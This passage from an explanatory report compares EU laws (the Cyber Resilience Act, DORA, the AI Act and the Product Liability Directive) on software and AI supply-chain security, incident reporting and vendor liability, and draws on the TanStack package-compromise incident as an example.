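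| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. | Secure design, checks on components, a bill of materials and security updates, from 11 December 2027 | Many purely hosted services, non-commercial open-source software, and duties for ordinary customers |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must manage technology risks, keep a register of suppliers, include certain terms in contracts and report major incidents. | None of its main duties | Customers outside finance, and specific tests for prompt injection or backdoors |

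The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, most of which were due to begin in August 2026. Once these duties apply, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to address data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate. They will also need written agreements with many of the companies that supply their components. An assistant that searches mail and drafts replies is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if a company used it to rank job applicants.

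The EU AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, argues that deployers can't rely on a supplier's account of an incident alone. In May 2026 an attacker used the release process of TanStack, an open-source library, to publish 84 malicious package versions. OpenAI found that the attack had affected two employees' devices, but saw no evidence that anyone had compromised customer data. Its findings covered OpenAI's systems, so a customer would still have to check whether it had installed one of the packages itself. Sharma doesn't claim that every such attack counts as a serious incident under the Act.

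The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also inform affected users. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product, so LiteLLM's October release would probably qualify if the Act covers LiteLLM. Many hosted services instead fall under the NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for cloud providers, among others.

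DORA comes closest to meeting JPMorgan's demands. It has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. For important functions, firms also need rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it. European authorities can supervise critical suppliers directly, and they named the first 19 in November 2025. Financial firms remain fully responsible for their own compliance, however much work they hand to a supplier.

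None of these three laws makes a vendor automatically repay what a customer loses in a breach. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes a little further for software sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data if a defective product caused the harm, and a contract can't exclude that liability. But only individuals can claim, so a small firm whose host leaks its files still has to rely mainly on its contract.
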